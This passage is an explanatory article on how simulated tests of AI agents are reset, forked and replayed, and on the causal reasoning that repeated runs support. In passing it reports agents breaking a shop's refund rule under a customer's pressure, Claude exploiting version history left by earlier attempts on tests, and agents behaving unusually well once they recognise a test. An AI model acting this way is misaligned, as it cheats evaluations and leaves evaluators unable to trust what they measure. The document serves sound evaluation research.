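# Repeating and resetting simulated tests of AI systems, and the limits of recreating the same situation

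## Running, resetting and re-running a simulated test

A simulated test runs an AI system in an artificial setting, such as a video game, a model road, a copy of a website or a set of mock office applications. Developers use these tests to find out what a system does before it handles real money or real traffic. Because the setting is software, a tester can stop a test halfway, save it, go back to an earlier moment and run it again. Engineers have long done this with ordinary programs, mostly to find faults. Testers do it with AI systems for a similar reason. When a system does something wrong in one run, they want to recreate the situation and find out why.

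### The agent, its environment and a simulated shop

Many of the systems under test are agents, AI systems that act over many steps instead of giving a single answer. An agent's environment is everything it acts on and receives information from. The agent chooses an action, such as a joystick movement, a mouse click or a database query. The environment carries it out and returns a response, such as a new screen or the text of a record. The agent then chooses its next action, and so on until the task ends or time runs out.

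The trajectory is the full sequence of actions and responses in one run. The state is everything at a given moment that can affect what happens next, and it usually includes much that the trajectory does not show. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

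Customer service is a popular setting for such tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent under test is a language model (a program that generates text) with a written shop policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The database is deterministic code, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result, but the simulated customer words its messages differently from run to run.

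A shop of this kind might have a rule that refunds go only to the payment method used for the order or to a gift card. A customer who bought a desk lamp with a credit card wants the refund sent to a PayPal account. The agent looks up the customer and the order, reads the rule, and explains that it can refund only to the card or a gift card. The customer calls this unacceptable and threatens to complain. The agent follows the rule in seven out of ten runs. In the other three, it calls the refund tool with the PayPal account, and the refund goes through because the tool's code doesn't check the rule.

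The lamp and the counts are fictional, but agents do fail in this way. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, broke the same refund rule in a benchmark shop, even though its instructions included the rule. The refund tool's lack of safeguards is also realistic. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk whose tool issues refunds even when the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as a real payments interface would.

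Mixed results from the same starting point are also common. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) ran each task in an updated version of the *τ-bench* shop four times. With a standard set-up, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5% of its attempts, but it succeeded all four times on only 24.6% of the tasks. The two figures would be equal if the model had either always succeeded or always failed on each task.

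### Seeds and resets

To find out why three of the ten runs went wrong, the tester first needs to be able to restart from the same point. This is difficult partly because of chance. The shop's designers may want a payment to fail now and then, as real payments do, and they produce such events with a pseudo-random generator, which calculates each number from the one before it.

A toy random number generator multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The starting number is called the seed. Seed 7 gives the draws 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, and seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. Suppose each payment in the test uses one draw and fails if the draw is below 2. Then the second payment fails in every run with seed 7, and the fifth fails in every run with seed 2. Real generators use far larger numbers, but the same seed still gives the same draws. The sequence of draws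 from one generator is a random stream, and its position is the number of draws already used.

A reset returns the environment to a defined starting state. Gymnasium's *Env*, a documentation page for a widely used software library for training and testing agents, describes a `reset()` command that starts a new episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and accepts a seed. If the tester supplies a seed, the random number generator restarts from that number. If the tester later calls `reset()` without one, the generator continues from its current position, and the new episode may open differently from the last.

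Gymnasium's documentation advises users to supply a seed only once, right after creating the environment. This suits training, where variety helps, but it makes later episodes harder to replay. The start of the fifth episode, for example, depends on how many random numbers the first four used, so a tester who wants to see it again has to repeat all five or give every episode its own seed.

Resetting a small database is easy because the tester can copy the original file back. Larger environments need more complex tools, and testers often use containers. A container is an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, including its files. Each container starts from an image, a fixed template that stays the same when the container's contents change. *WebArena* (2023), a test of agents on copies of websites, keeps each site and its database in a separate image. To reset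 a site, the tester deletes the running container and starts a new one from the image.

Coding tests work similarly. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which asks agents to write whole programs from scratch, gives each task its own image with the required software already installed. When the agent finishes, the test copies its code into a fresh container and grades it there, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the result. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) likewise includes the source code and the software it depends on in the image. Its tests then need no downloads at run time, which removes one more thing that could change between runs.

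For tests that involve a whole desktop, testers use a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. *OSWorld* (2024) first restores the machine to a saved copy of its initial settings. It then loads the files for the task and runs any set-up commands, such as turning an open slide presentation to page five. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which uses Windows machines, puts all changes in a temporary layer on top of a fixed base image and deletes that layer when the test ends. *OS-Omni* (2026) covers six platforms and uses different methods for different devices. It restores virtual machines for Linux and Windows, clones them for macOS, and resets an emulator (software that imitates another machine) for Android.

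Testers do not always use a reset when one is available. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that *WebArena* and two of its successors keep their state from one task to the next, so an agent's changes in one task can contaminate later ones. Their benchmark resets its containers before every task. In the lamp shop, if the agent issued a forbidden refund and the shop was not reset, the next run would start with a refund already on the order, which would make it a different test. Leftover state can also help an agent. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

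### Snapshots and forks

A reset returns the test to its beginning, but the interesting moment often comes much later. To resume from a later point, the tester needs a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the state at that point.

Old video games are a simple example of a simulated test that can be saved and reset. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects AI agents to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Its save-state command stores the contents of the console's memory, registers (the small stores inside the processor) and address counters, and its restore-state command puts them back. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so a saved state takes up very little space.

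A new run that starts from a restored point in the middle of an earlier run is a fork. Bellemare and colleagues used forks for planning. Before each move, a search program tried out many continuations on the emulator and picked the most promising one. On the game *Asterix*, their better search method scored 290,700 points, against 987 for the best agent that had learned to play without such trials. The comparison is uneven because the search program could look ahead with a perfect model of the game, but it gives some idea of how much being able to go back helps.

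In the lamp shop, the natural place for a snapshot is just after the customer threatens to complain. The snapshot has to include the database, the customer's script and the messages so far, including the agent's own record of its tool calls. The tester can then make a fork that removes the threat and leaves everything else unchanged. A control fork, in which the tester changes nothing, shows how much the runs differ by chance. Both forks depend on the snapshot being complete, which it may well not be in larger systems.

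Snapshots of larger systems also take a lot of storage and time. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), starting a single *WebArena* shopping site takes several gigabytes of storage and tens of seconds. *WEBSERV* cuts the start to under a second by copying only the blocks of data that change, and it can clone a running container. This makes it practical to fork a web task partway through.

### Replaying a recording

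Snapshots save states. A replay makes use of the recorded trajectory instead, and feeds back either the actions or the responses.

The technique comes from debugging, the search for faults in ordinary software. A programmer normally finds a fault by running the program repeatedly and narrowing down where it goes wrong. This fails if the fault appears only now and then. Programs that do several things at once are particularly hard to debug this way, because their behaviour can depend on which part finishes first. In *Execution replay and debugging*, Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux note that even attaching a debugging tool changes the timing and may make the program behave differently. Their survey describes a remedy that records one run and then uses the recording to control the next.

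*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool begun at Mozilla that records a program's run and replays it. Processors are mostly deterministic, so the same instructions and data usually produce the same result. rr therefore records only every input from outside the program and the outcome of every chance event inside it, and recomputes everything else during replay.

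The log mainly contains the results of system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system for things like the contents of a file, and the exact moment of each interruption. To stop two parts of a program from racing to change the same memory, rr runs only one at a time and records when it switches.

During the replay, the program receives the recorded results in place of new ones, and its memory passes through the same values as before, with a few exceptions. When the program reads a file, for example, rr supplies the recorded contents without opening the file. For programs that do little in parallel, O'Callahan and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than a factor of two. A programmer can therefore leave the recorder on until a rare fault occurs, then examine that run as often as necessary.

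The same recipe fits the simulated shop, and the tester can draw the boundary in two places. The first is around the shop. In the design of Yao and colleagues, each tool call is a fixed function *T* that takes the current database *s* and the agent's action *a*, and returns a new database *s′* and a response *o*:

*T*(*s*, *a*) = (*s′*, *o*)

Anyone with the original database and the ordered list of calls can rebuild the database as it stood at every step, without running a language model. Mohammadi used this to create test cases. He took the call list of a correct run, edited one step (by removing the eligibility check, for example) and replayed the edited list in a fresh copy of the support desk. The software itself produced every response in the faulty run, so nobody had to write any by hand.

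This kind of replay shows exactly when the PayPal refund entered the database, but not why the agent made the call, because the agent is not running. The tester can only investigate why by running the model again and replaying the recorded responses from everything outside the agent. This works only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before, and a language model may make different ones even on identical input.

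### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Scientists have several words for getting a result a second time, and they have not always used them in the same way. The definitions here are those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* gives them as follows:

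- **Repeatability:** researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- **Reproducibility:** an independent group can obtain the same result with the original authors' software and data.
- **Replicability:** an independent group can obtain the same result with software and data that it has developed entirely by itself.

For the lamp shop, this means running the test again in the same laboratory, sending the shop to another laboratory, or having another laboratory build its own shop from scratch. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" that year to match other sciences, so older computing papers may use the two terms the other way round.

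None of the three requires two runs to be identical. The superseded version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) takes repeatability from the standard vocabulary of physical measurement, where a repeated result has to agree with the first to a stated precision. If a laboratory claimed only a rough rate, its result may be repeatable even if it counts three forbidden refunds in ten runs and four in the next ten. Exact replay is much stricter, because every later event must be the same as in the original.

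The same vocabulary lists the conditions for repeatability: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, within a short time. Human subjects do not fit these conditions well. A shop clerk who has already dealt with the angry customer remembers it, and that memory cannot be erased before the next run. A language model comes closer, at least if it has no separate memory. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same during the test, and each new conversation starts without any text from earlier ones.

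Live services are also difficult because other people keep changing them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists page layouts, account history and defences against automated visitors among the things that disturb tests on real websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes how WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, became less reliable as the sites changed. *WebHarbor* replaces such sites with local copies that a tester can reset. *OSWorld 2.0* does the same for sites that hold information essential to its tasks, but its agents can still search the open web, which testers cannot reset.

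## What a repeated run can show, and what must stay the same

The tester in the lamp shop suspects that the customer's threat to complain makes the agent break the refund rule. To find out, the tester needs to know what the agent would have done in the same conversation without the threat. Statisticians knew of a difficulty in answering such questions about cause and effect long before anyone tested AI agents.

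### Holland's fundamental problem

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes the difficulty with a model that builds on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. The model is about units, which can be people, plots of land or pieces of equipment. Each unit *u* can receive a treatment *t* or a control *c*, and it has a potential outcome for each. *Y*(*u*, *t*) is the result if it receives the treatment, and *Y*(*u*, *c*) is the result if it receives the control. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

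*Y*(*u*, *t*) − *Y*(*u*, *c*)

A unit receives one treatment or the other, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The test at the end of the year gives the child's score under the new programme, but not the score the same child would have had under the standard one. Teaching the standard programme a year later doesn't help, because the child is now older and already knows some arithmetic. *Causal programming* (2018) likewise counts a patient who goes untreated at first and receives treatment later as two different units.

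There are two general ways around the problem. In what Holland calls the statistical solution, researchers estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. They might assign children to the two programmes at random and compare the average scores. If the programme helps some children and harms others, the average effect is a poor guide to the effect on any one child.

The scientific solution assumes that something stays the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch turned it on. They assume that the room responds the same way from one moment to the next (temporal stability), and that having first left the switch off does not change what happens when they flick it (causal transience). If the light had already been flickering for no apparent reason, they would have to doubt their conclusion. A scientist can also compare two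 units, assuming they are so alike that they would respond identically, which Holland calls unit homogeneity. Careful preparation makes this assumption plausible but never certain.

### Why a simulation seems to escape the problem

In the lamp shop, the tester can start two forks from the same snapshot, one with the threat and one without, and watch both. If the saved state is the unit, the tester seems to have observed both of its potential outcomes.

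Restoring a deterministic program from a complete snapshot comes close to recreating the same situation, because identical copies behave identically. A programmer can copy every bit, which gives a closer match than a laboratory scientist can get by trying to make two samples alike.

However, the copy covers only what the snapshot includes, and the agent's choices may involve chance. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) discusses simulations that place a computer replica of each person under both treatment and control. The real person's second outcome remains unobserved, and the usefulness of the simulated substitute depends on the quality of the simulator. Similarly, the forks show what the agent does in the simulated shop, not what it would have done with a real customer.

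According to *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), starting a fork from a frozen state and changing one declared factor allows a controlled comparison, but it does not by itself prove what caused any difference in the results. The tester still has to state the assumptions, the number of repeats and any other factors that could explain the difference.

### The argument from repetition

For the lamp shop and tests like it, the assumptions come down to five premises:

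1. The restored state matches the original in everything that affects the future.
2. The forks differ only in the named change.
3. Any remaining chance is either the same in both forks or averages out over enough runs.
4. The repetition does not alter the agent, and the agent does not recognise it.
5. The simulated situation resembles the one of interest.

The conclusion is that the named change caused the difference in outcome. Suppose 100 control forks, which keep the threat, produce 30 forbidden refunds, and 100 forks without the threat produce 10. If all five premises hold, the threat raised the rate of forbidden refunds by about 20 percentage points.

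Premise 1 would be false if, for example, the shop kept a list of recent complaints in memory that the agent could consult, and the snapshot left it out. Both forks would then start with an empty list, so comparing them would still be fair but might not explain the original failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make this distinction in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Forks from one restored copy can be compared with each other, but to connect them to the original run, the tester also has to check that an unedited fork behaves as the original did. If the tester restores a separate copy for each fork, the copies may differ from each other, and then even the comparison between forks fails.

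Premise 2 is a problem because it is hard to change only one thing. If the tester deletes the threat, the conversation also becomes shorter, and the agent may respond to that. Replacing the threat with a neutral message of the same length would be better. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative, so the tester has to say what takes the threat's place.

In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an agent works in the simulated back office of an online retailer, and a second model tries to repair a failed run by replacing a single action. An action can include free text, such as the reason for a refund, which the second model could use to send the agent advice. The test therefore discards the free text before carrying out the action.

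An edit can also produce a situation that could not have occurred. Suppose the agent has already issued the PayPal refund, and the tester deletes that call from the agent's history but leaves the refund in the database. The agent now sees a refund that its history doesn't explain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the tester should then either fork before the mistake or change the history and the database together.

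If premise 3 is false, the tester may mistake luck for an effect. For example, the agent might make a forbidden refund 30% of the time with the threat and 10% of the time without it, with independent chance in each fork. A single pair of forks would then have a 27% probability of a forbidden refund only with the threat, a 7% probability of one only without the threat, and a 66% probability of no difference, so one pair is weak evidence about this agent.

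To allow for luck, Canale and Soulis let the agent continue five times after the replacement action and five times after its own original action. They call the second set a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the placebo, so four successes against one would give 60 percentage points. Because the agent restarts in both sets, the subtraction also removes any effect of restarting.

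They kept only failed runs in which the placebo succeeded at most once in five attempts, and the average success rate among those was 3.5%. This makes the effect of each repair easier to measure, but it favours failures that recur consistently. The lamp-shop agent follows the rule in seven runs out of ten, so its failed runs would rarely qualify.

Premise 4 applies Holland's causal transience to agents. If the agent keeps notes on the first fork and reads them in the second, the forks differ in more than the threat. A different problem arises if the agent recognises the test, because it may then behave unusually well in both forks. The comparison would then measure how a threat affects an agent that has detected that the customer is fictional.

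The first four premises are enough for a conclusion about the simulated shop, and premise 5 extends it to a real shop. Laudy proposes comparing the simulation with real outcomes wherever these exist, and gives a bound on the error. For a yes-or-no outcome, if each simulated rate is within *ε* of the real rate, the simulated effect is within 2*ε* of the real effect. For example, if both simulated rates in the lamp shop are within 5 percentage points of the real rates, a simulated effect of 20 points means a real effect of between 10 and 30 points. A simulator that is accurate for calm customers may still be inaccurate for angry ones, and a tester with records of only calm customers cannot check this.

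Even when every premise holds, the change may not be the only cause. Holland quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that a factor found by this kind of comparison may be "an indispensable part of the cause". In the lamp shop, a refund tool that checked the rule would also have prevented the forbidden refunds. The threat and the missing check are both causes, and which one to fix is a practical decision.

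### Grades of sameness

Premise 1 depends on what counts as the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the situation at a given step into three parts. The environment state is the contents of the simulated world, such as its database and files. The process state is the state of the running programs, including open connections and the positions of random streams. The agent-visible history is what the agent has seen and done so far. A tester can restore one part but not another, so it helps to distinguish several grades of sameness.

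| Grade | What matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting description | The task, the instructions and the set-up | The machine, its memory, software versions and chance events |
| Same visible transcript | The messages, actions and responses so far | Records that nobody has looked up, clocks and random streams |
| Same full state | The environment state, the process state, the history and the agent itself | Later events, if new chance enters |
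| Exact replay | Every later event | Nothing that the tester compares |
| Distributional equality | The probability of each outcome | The course of any single run |

Starting from the same description does not guarantee the same result. Microsoft (2026) describes a developer whose colleague gets a different score on a test with the same scenario and set-up. One possible reason is the hardware. Engineers at Anthropic varied the memory available to agents on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in software, with ten attempts at each problem. Scores rose with memory, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic had found a larger effect on another coding test, where some models chose approaches that needed a lot of memory and others chose ones that needed less, so the memory limit determined which approach worked.

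The grades do not form a simple ranking. Restoring the same full state gives an exact replay only if all later chance events are also the same. If those events are drawn afresh, the result is distributional equality. Two different states can also produce the same failure rate, so equal rates do not prove that the tester restored the original state.

*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) divides "replay" more finely, into seven separate claims, for software that records an agent's run as a log of events. These include that the order of events matches, that the rebuilt state matches, that the agent takes the same path, and that it reaches the same decision. Two runs can reach the same decision by different paths. In the lamp shop, both may end in a refusal, one because the agent read the rule and the other because it could not find the PayPal account.

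Nakajima also shows that a log can be enough to rebuild a run's recorded state but not enough to resume the run. In 5,540 public logs, he could rebuild the recorded state at all 317,296 points he tried. At 36,251 of those points, the log so far included a request to a model but not the answer, so it was not enough to resume the run.

### Three hard cases

Two runs can produce identical transcripts even when their databases differ, because an agent sees only the records it asks for. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for such differences by rerunning the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents act by writing code. In four cases, a replay with one seed set at the start matched the original's printed output and final verdict but left different rows in the phone app's database. Liu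 and Lu did not test whether those differences would have affected an attempt to repair the run.

In the lamp shop, the transcript might match while the customer's other orders differ. That difference would matter only if the agent looked at those orders, as it might in a fork where it no longer faced a threat and went on to check the customer's earlier refunds. A matching transcript is weaker evidence for a fork than for a plain repetition, because the tester's change may send the agent into parts of the database that the original run never touched. The technical report *Occamy-1.0* (2026) makes a similar point about replaying an agent's work: "Tokens tell only half of the story." Its method also reconstructs the files, services and login sessions, and rejects a replay if their fingerprints do not match.

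**Identical databases with different clocks.** Suppose the simulated shop accepts refunds for 30 days, and the tester takes a snapshot 29 days after a purchase and restores it a week later. If the shop reads the computer's real clock, the refund is now too late, even though the database is identical. The restored test neither replays the original exactly nor produces the same distribution of results. More runs will not help, because the clock is wrong in all of them. The tester can prevent this by giving the shop a simulated clock and saving its time with the snapshot.

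Two replays can also have matching databases but random generators at different positions, though the consequences may be milder. Liu and Lu replayed one AppWorld run twice, with matching database rows, and then sent both replays the same request for a password reset code. The visible responses were identical, but the apps stored different codes. When they set both random generators to the same seed just before the request, the codes matched. Either code would have worked equally well, so although the replays were not exact, the difference does not show that any outcome had become more or less likely.

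Two replays of the same run also differed in a more serious way. The run included 20 logins, and at each one the app issued a token, a piece of text that serves as a temporary pass. All 20 tokens were identical in one replay, as in the original log, but they all differed in the other. The transcripts still matched because the code printed only the first token. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one again. In the replay with identical tokens, logging out had also cancelled the first token, so the app rejected it. In the other replay, the first token still worked, and the program could change a playlist. Comparing databases could not have revealed this difference because the app kept its list of cancelled tokens outside the database.

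*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that lets agents return to an earlier state after a mistake. The system restores the environment but deliberately keeps the agent's context, the text it has to work with, so the agent can remember what failed and avoid it.

Repeating a run while the agent remembers the previous one is useful for finishing a job but unsuitable for finding a cause. If the lamp-shop agent remembers that the customer didn't carry out the threat last time, it may hold firm in the second run for that reason. The environment state and the process state are the same, but the agent-visible history is different. If the agent has no separate memory, the tester can fix this by starting a new conversation from the saved messages. If the agent stores notes elsewhere, the tester needs to restore those too.

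### Which questions need exact replay

Exact replay lets a programmer answer questions about one particular run, such as whether a correction prevents a rare fault under exactly the conditions that produced it. It is also a sensitive test of a snapshot. If a fixed script replaces the language model, a single mismatch shows that the restored run has departed from the original, whereas a small change in a failure rate may take hundreds of runs to detect.

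Other questions are about how often something happens, such as whether the threat makes forbidden refunds more common or a new instruction makes them rarer. For these, distributional equality is enough, but the tester needs many runs with independent chance events. Ten exact replays of one failure are only one observation of the agent's behaviour. Liu and Lu make this distinction in their own study, where repeating each replay with the same seed checked that the replay worked but did not estimate how often an agent fails.

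The two kinds of question are easy to confuse. The forks with and without the threat gave failure rates of 30% and 10%. Suppose the tester now asks whether one particular failed run would have gone well without the threat. The answer depends on how the outcomes pair up, which the two rates leave open:

- At one extreme, every run that fails without the threat also fails with it. The threat then makes the difference in 20 out of every 30 failures.
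- At the other extreme, no run fails both ways. The threat then makes the difference in all 30 failures, and it also prevents 10 failures that would have happened without it.

The probability that removing the threat would have prevented the run's failure is therefore between two thirds and one. More independent runs would make the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range to a single value.

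Laudy makes the same distinction for simulations of people. Estimating average effects requires only that the simulator get the distribution of outcomes right under each condition. Estimating effects on individuals also requires the correct link between each person's outcomes under the two conditions. A simulator can create such a link by using the same random draws under both conditions, but nobody can check it against real people, because each person only ever has one of the two outcomes.

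In the lamp shop, the tester could likewise give both forks the same draws and see what happens in each. This would answer the question for one simulated run with those draws, but it would not show that a real conversation would have turned out the same way.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who publishes an explanation of an agent failure to state which kind of repetition it relies on. They add that exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's computers. With such a model, the tester can still check whether the threat makes forbidden refunds more common, but may be unable to determine whether it caused the forbidden refund in run eight.

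## Seeds and the chance events of a simulated world

Premise 3 of the argument from repetition requires that chance be the same in both forks or average out over enough runs. Giving both forks the same seed makes chance the same only if each random draw serves the same purpose in both, and a small difference in what the agent does can prevent that.

### One extra draw

With seed 7, the toy generator from earlier gives the draws 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. A payment in the lamp shop fails if its draw is below 2, so the first two payments to fail are the second and the eleventh.

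Suppose the shop also uses this generator to vary its delivery estimates by a day or two. In one fork, the agent asks for an estimate between the first and second payments. The estimate uses up the 1, so the second payment gets the 8 and goes through. The next failure now comes at the tenth payment. If the agent asks for the estimate before the first payment, the first payment fails. The seed is 7 every time, so a careless tester might conclude that delivery estimates affect payments.

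The usual remedy is a separate random stream for each purpose. If payments and delivery estimates each have their own generator, the agent can ask for any number of estimates and the second payment still fails. An extra payment would still change the random numbers used for all later payments. To prevent that, the shop's designers can calculate a new seed for each event from its identifying details, such as the order number and the attempt number. The first attempt to pay for a given order then gets the same random draw in every fork.

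Separate streams must not overlap. The toy generator has only 16 possible numbers, which form a single loop, so seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7 and then the same 6, 1, 8 that seed 7 gives. A delivery stream that started from 2 would soon repeat the payment stream. Real generators have far longer loops, but their streams still need starting points that are far apart. A tester who forks a run partway through also needs the position of every stream at that point, which a snapshot may leave out.

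### A test suite with fixed worlds

Designers can also avoid shifted draws by making every random choice before the agent's first action. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites, including a shop, a calendar and a code repository. Each task has a fixed seed that determines all the data in its world, such as the user profiles, the items on sale and the contents of messages. After that, nothing on the website depends on chance, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

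To create a task, a program picks requirements, such as a bag that costs at most $300 and is rated at least 3.5. It writes them into the instruction and fills the shop so that exactly one item meets them all. It can also add decoys that look the same in the search results but differ in a detail, such as the seller, that appears only on the item's own page.

Because the program plants the decoys, testers can choose how many to include. In tasks with at least one decoy, all six agents that Chung and colleagues tested became worse at finding the right item as the number of decoys rose. With three decoys, the two strongest agents lost roughly 10% of the success they had with one, and the other four lost between 26% and 49%.

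The seed makes the simulated world repeatable, but an agent may still act differently from one run to the next. Three of the six agents always picked the most probable token, which removes random sampling. Two others ran on their providers' computers, where Chung and colleagues could not guarantee identical answers, although they saw little variation. An agent that works from screenshots might also see a page before it has finished loading, so the test waits briefly after each action.

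This control makes the tests less realistic. The imitation sites leave out personalised recommendations, pages that load piece by piece, and content that changes while the agent works. A separate problem is that a world that never changes is easier to memorise.

### Common random numbers

The method of common random numbers exposes two agents to the same chance events, so luck accounts for less of the difference between their scores. A short calculation gives the size of the benefit.

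Let *X* be 1 if the first agent succeeds in a run and 0 if it fails, and let *Y* be the same for the second agent. The tester wants to know the average of *X* − *Y*. The number of pairs of runs this takes depends on the variance of *X* − *Y*, which is its average squared distance from its mean. If *x* and *y* are the distances of *X* and *Y* from their own means, then *X* − *Y* is at a distance of *x* − *y* from its mean. The square of that is *x*² + *y*² − 2*xy*, and taking averages gives:

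Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var *X* + Var *Y* − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The last term contains the covariance, the average of *xy*, which is positive if the agents tend to succeed in the same runs and zero if their runs are independent.

Suppose the agents succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. An outcome that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the two variances are 0.24 and 0.25. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of these, 0.49 per pair.

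If both agents face the same chance events, and the weaker agent succeeds only where the stronger one does, then both succeed in 50% of pairs, only the stronger succeeds in 10%, and both fail in 40%. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the variance of the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.49 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.09. The tester therefore needs about 5.4 times fewer pairs for the same precision. Measuring the 10-point difference with a standard error of 3 points takes about 544 independent pairs but only 100 coupled ones.

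Sharing chance events can also make the comparison noisier. A failed payment might confuse one agent but prompt the other to reread the rules. In the extreme case, the two agents never fail together, the covariance is −0.2, and the variance rises to 0.89. The average difference is still 10 points, so sharing chance events affects how many runs the tester needs but not the result they converge to.

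The gain is smaller for the lamp-shop forks, which fail 30% of the time with the threat and 10% without it. With independent forks, the difference in outcome has a variance of 0.30 per pair. If every run that fails without the threat also fails with it, the variance is 0.16, so the tester needs a little over half as many pairs for the same precision.

The benefit of shared random draws depends on the two runs staying similar. Once one agent takes a payment while the other is still questioning the customer, the same draws may determine different events, and the later parts of the runs may share few chance events. If those later parts decide the outcome, the covariance will be close to zero and the tester gains almost nothing. Using a separate random stream for each purpose helps because the draws for that purpose stay aligned even if the agents differ in other ways. The tester can also check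 for a gain by estimating the covariance from the first batch of pairs.

### Coupling the word choices of language models

The shared chance events described so far come from the environment. A language model adds more randomness, because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) make two models share this randomness too.

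Their sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number to it, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. To couple two models, the tester runs both with the same seed, so that the same token at the same position gets the same random number in both answers.

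The method also works for one model with two different inputs. Suppose the lamp-shop agent's decision is a single token, "refund" or "refuse", and the probability of "refund" is 0.3 with the threat and 0.1 without it. In one run, the random numbers are 1.5 for "refund" and 0.2 for "refuse".

| | Total for "refund" | Total for "refuse" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the threat | −1.20 + 1.5 = 0.30 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | Refund |
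| Without the threat | −2.30 + 1.5 = −0.80 | −0.11 + 0.2 = 0.09 | Refuse |

With these random numbers, the threat causes the refund. In this example, the threat can never prevent one. It makes "refund" more probable, so any random numbers that lead to a refund without the threat also lead to one with it. Across many runs, the threat would change the decision to a refund in 20% of cases.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same technique to generate alternative versions of students' writing. It records the random numbers behind a text, changes the model's input, and reuses the numbers. If a tester compared two forks this way, the answer for a single run would depend partly on the sampler. With more than two possible tokens, another sampler could give each token the same probability but pair the two forks' outcomes differently.

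Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how much coupling reduces the number of samples needed on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times with different seeds. On college computer science, coupling two Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights took 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between their scores with the same error of about 3.4 percentage points. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. Very different models had essentially uncorrelated scores, so coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

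This makes the method most useful for comparing versions of one model, for example before and after a small change in training. Both versions must use the same set of tokens, and the tester needs access to their probabilities, which commercial providers may not share. Long answers could also weaken the coupling, because once the two models choose different words, they are continuing different texts. Even so, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found similar savings on mathematics and programming problems, where answers are longer.

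Coupling is more of a problem when the tester counts wins, where an agent wins if it succeeds and the other fails. If the two agents with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 run independently, the stronger wins 30% of the time and the weaker 20%. If the weaker agent succeeds only where the stronger does, the stronger wins 10% of the time and the weaker never wins. The gap is 10 points either way, but coupling changes the win rates, and testers often rank three or more models by their average win rates.

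Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models in which the model that ranks last under independent sampling ranks first under coupling. They also found a smaller change in practice, when another language model judged answers to 500 questions. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first under independent sampling, but only the original ranked first under coupling. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the sampling was done.

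### Simulators that vary on a fixed seed

A seed controls only the numbers that a program draws from its random number generator. Some simulators give different results even when every seed is the same. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, a program for making video games.

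A game engine repeatedly reads the inputs, uses the laws of physics to move everything forward by a small time step, and draws the picture. Players care more about smooth movement than exact repetition, so many games set the length of each step to the time the previous picture took. The steps are therefore longer on a busy computer, which changes the results of the physics calculations.

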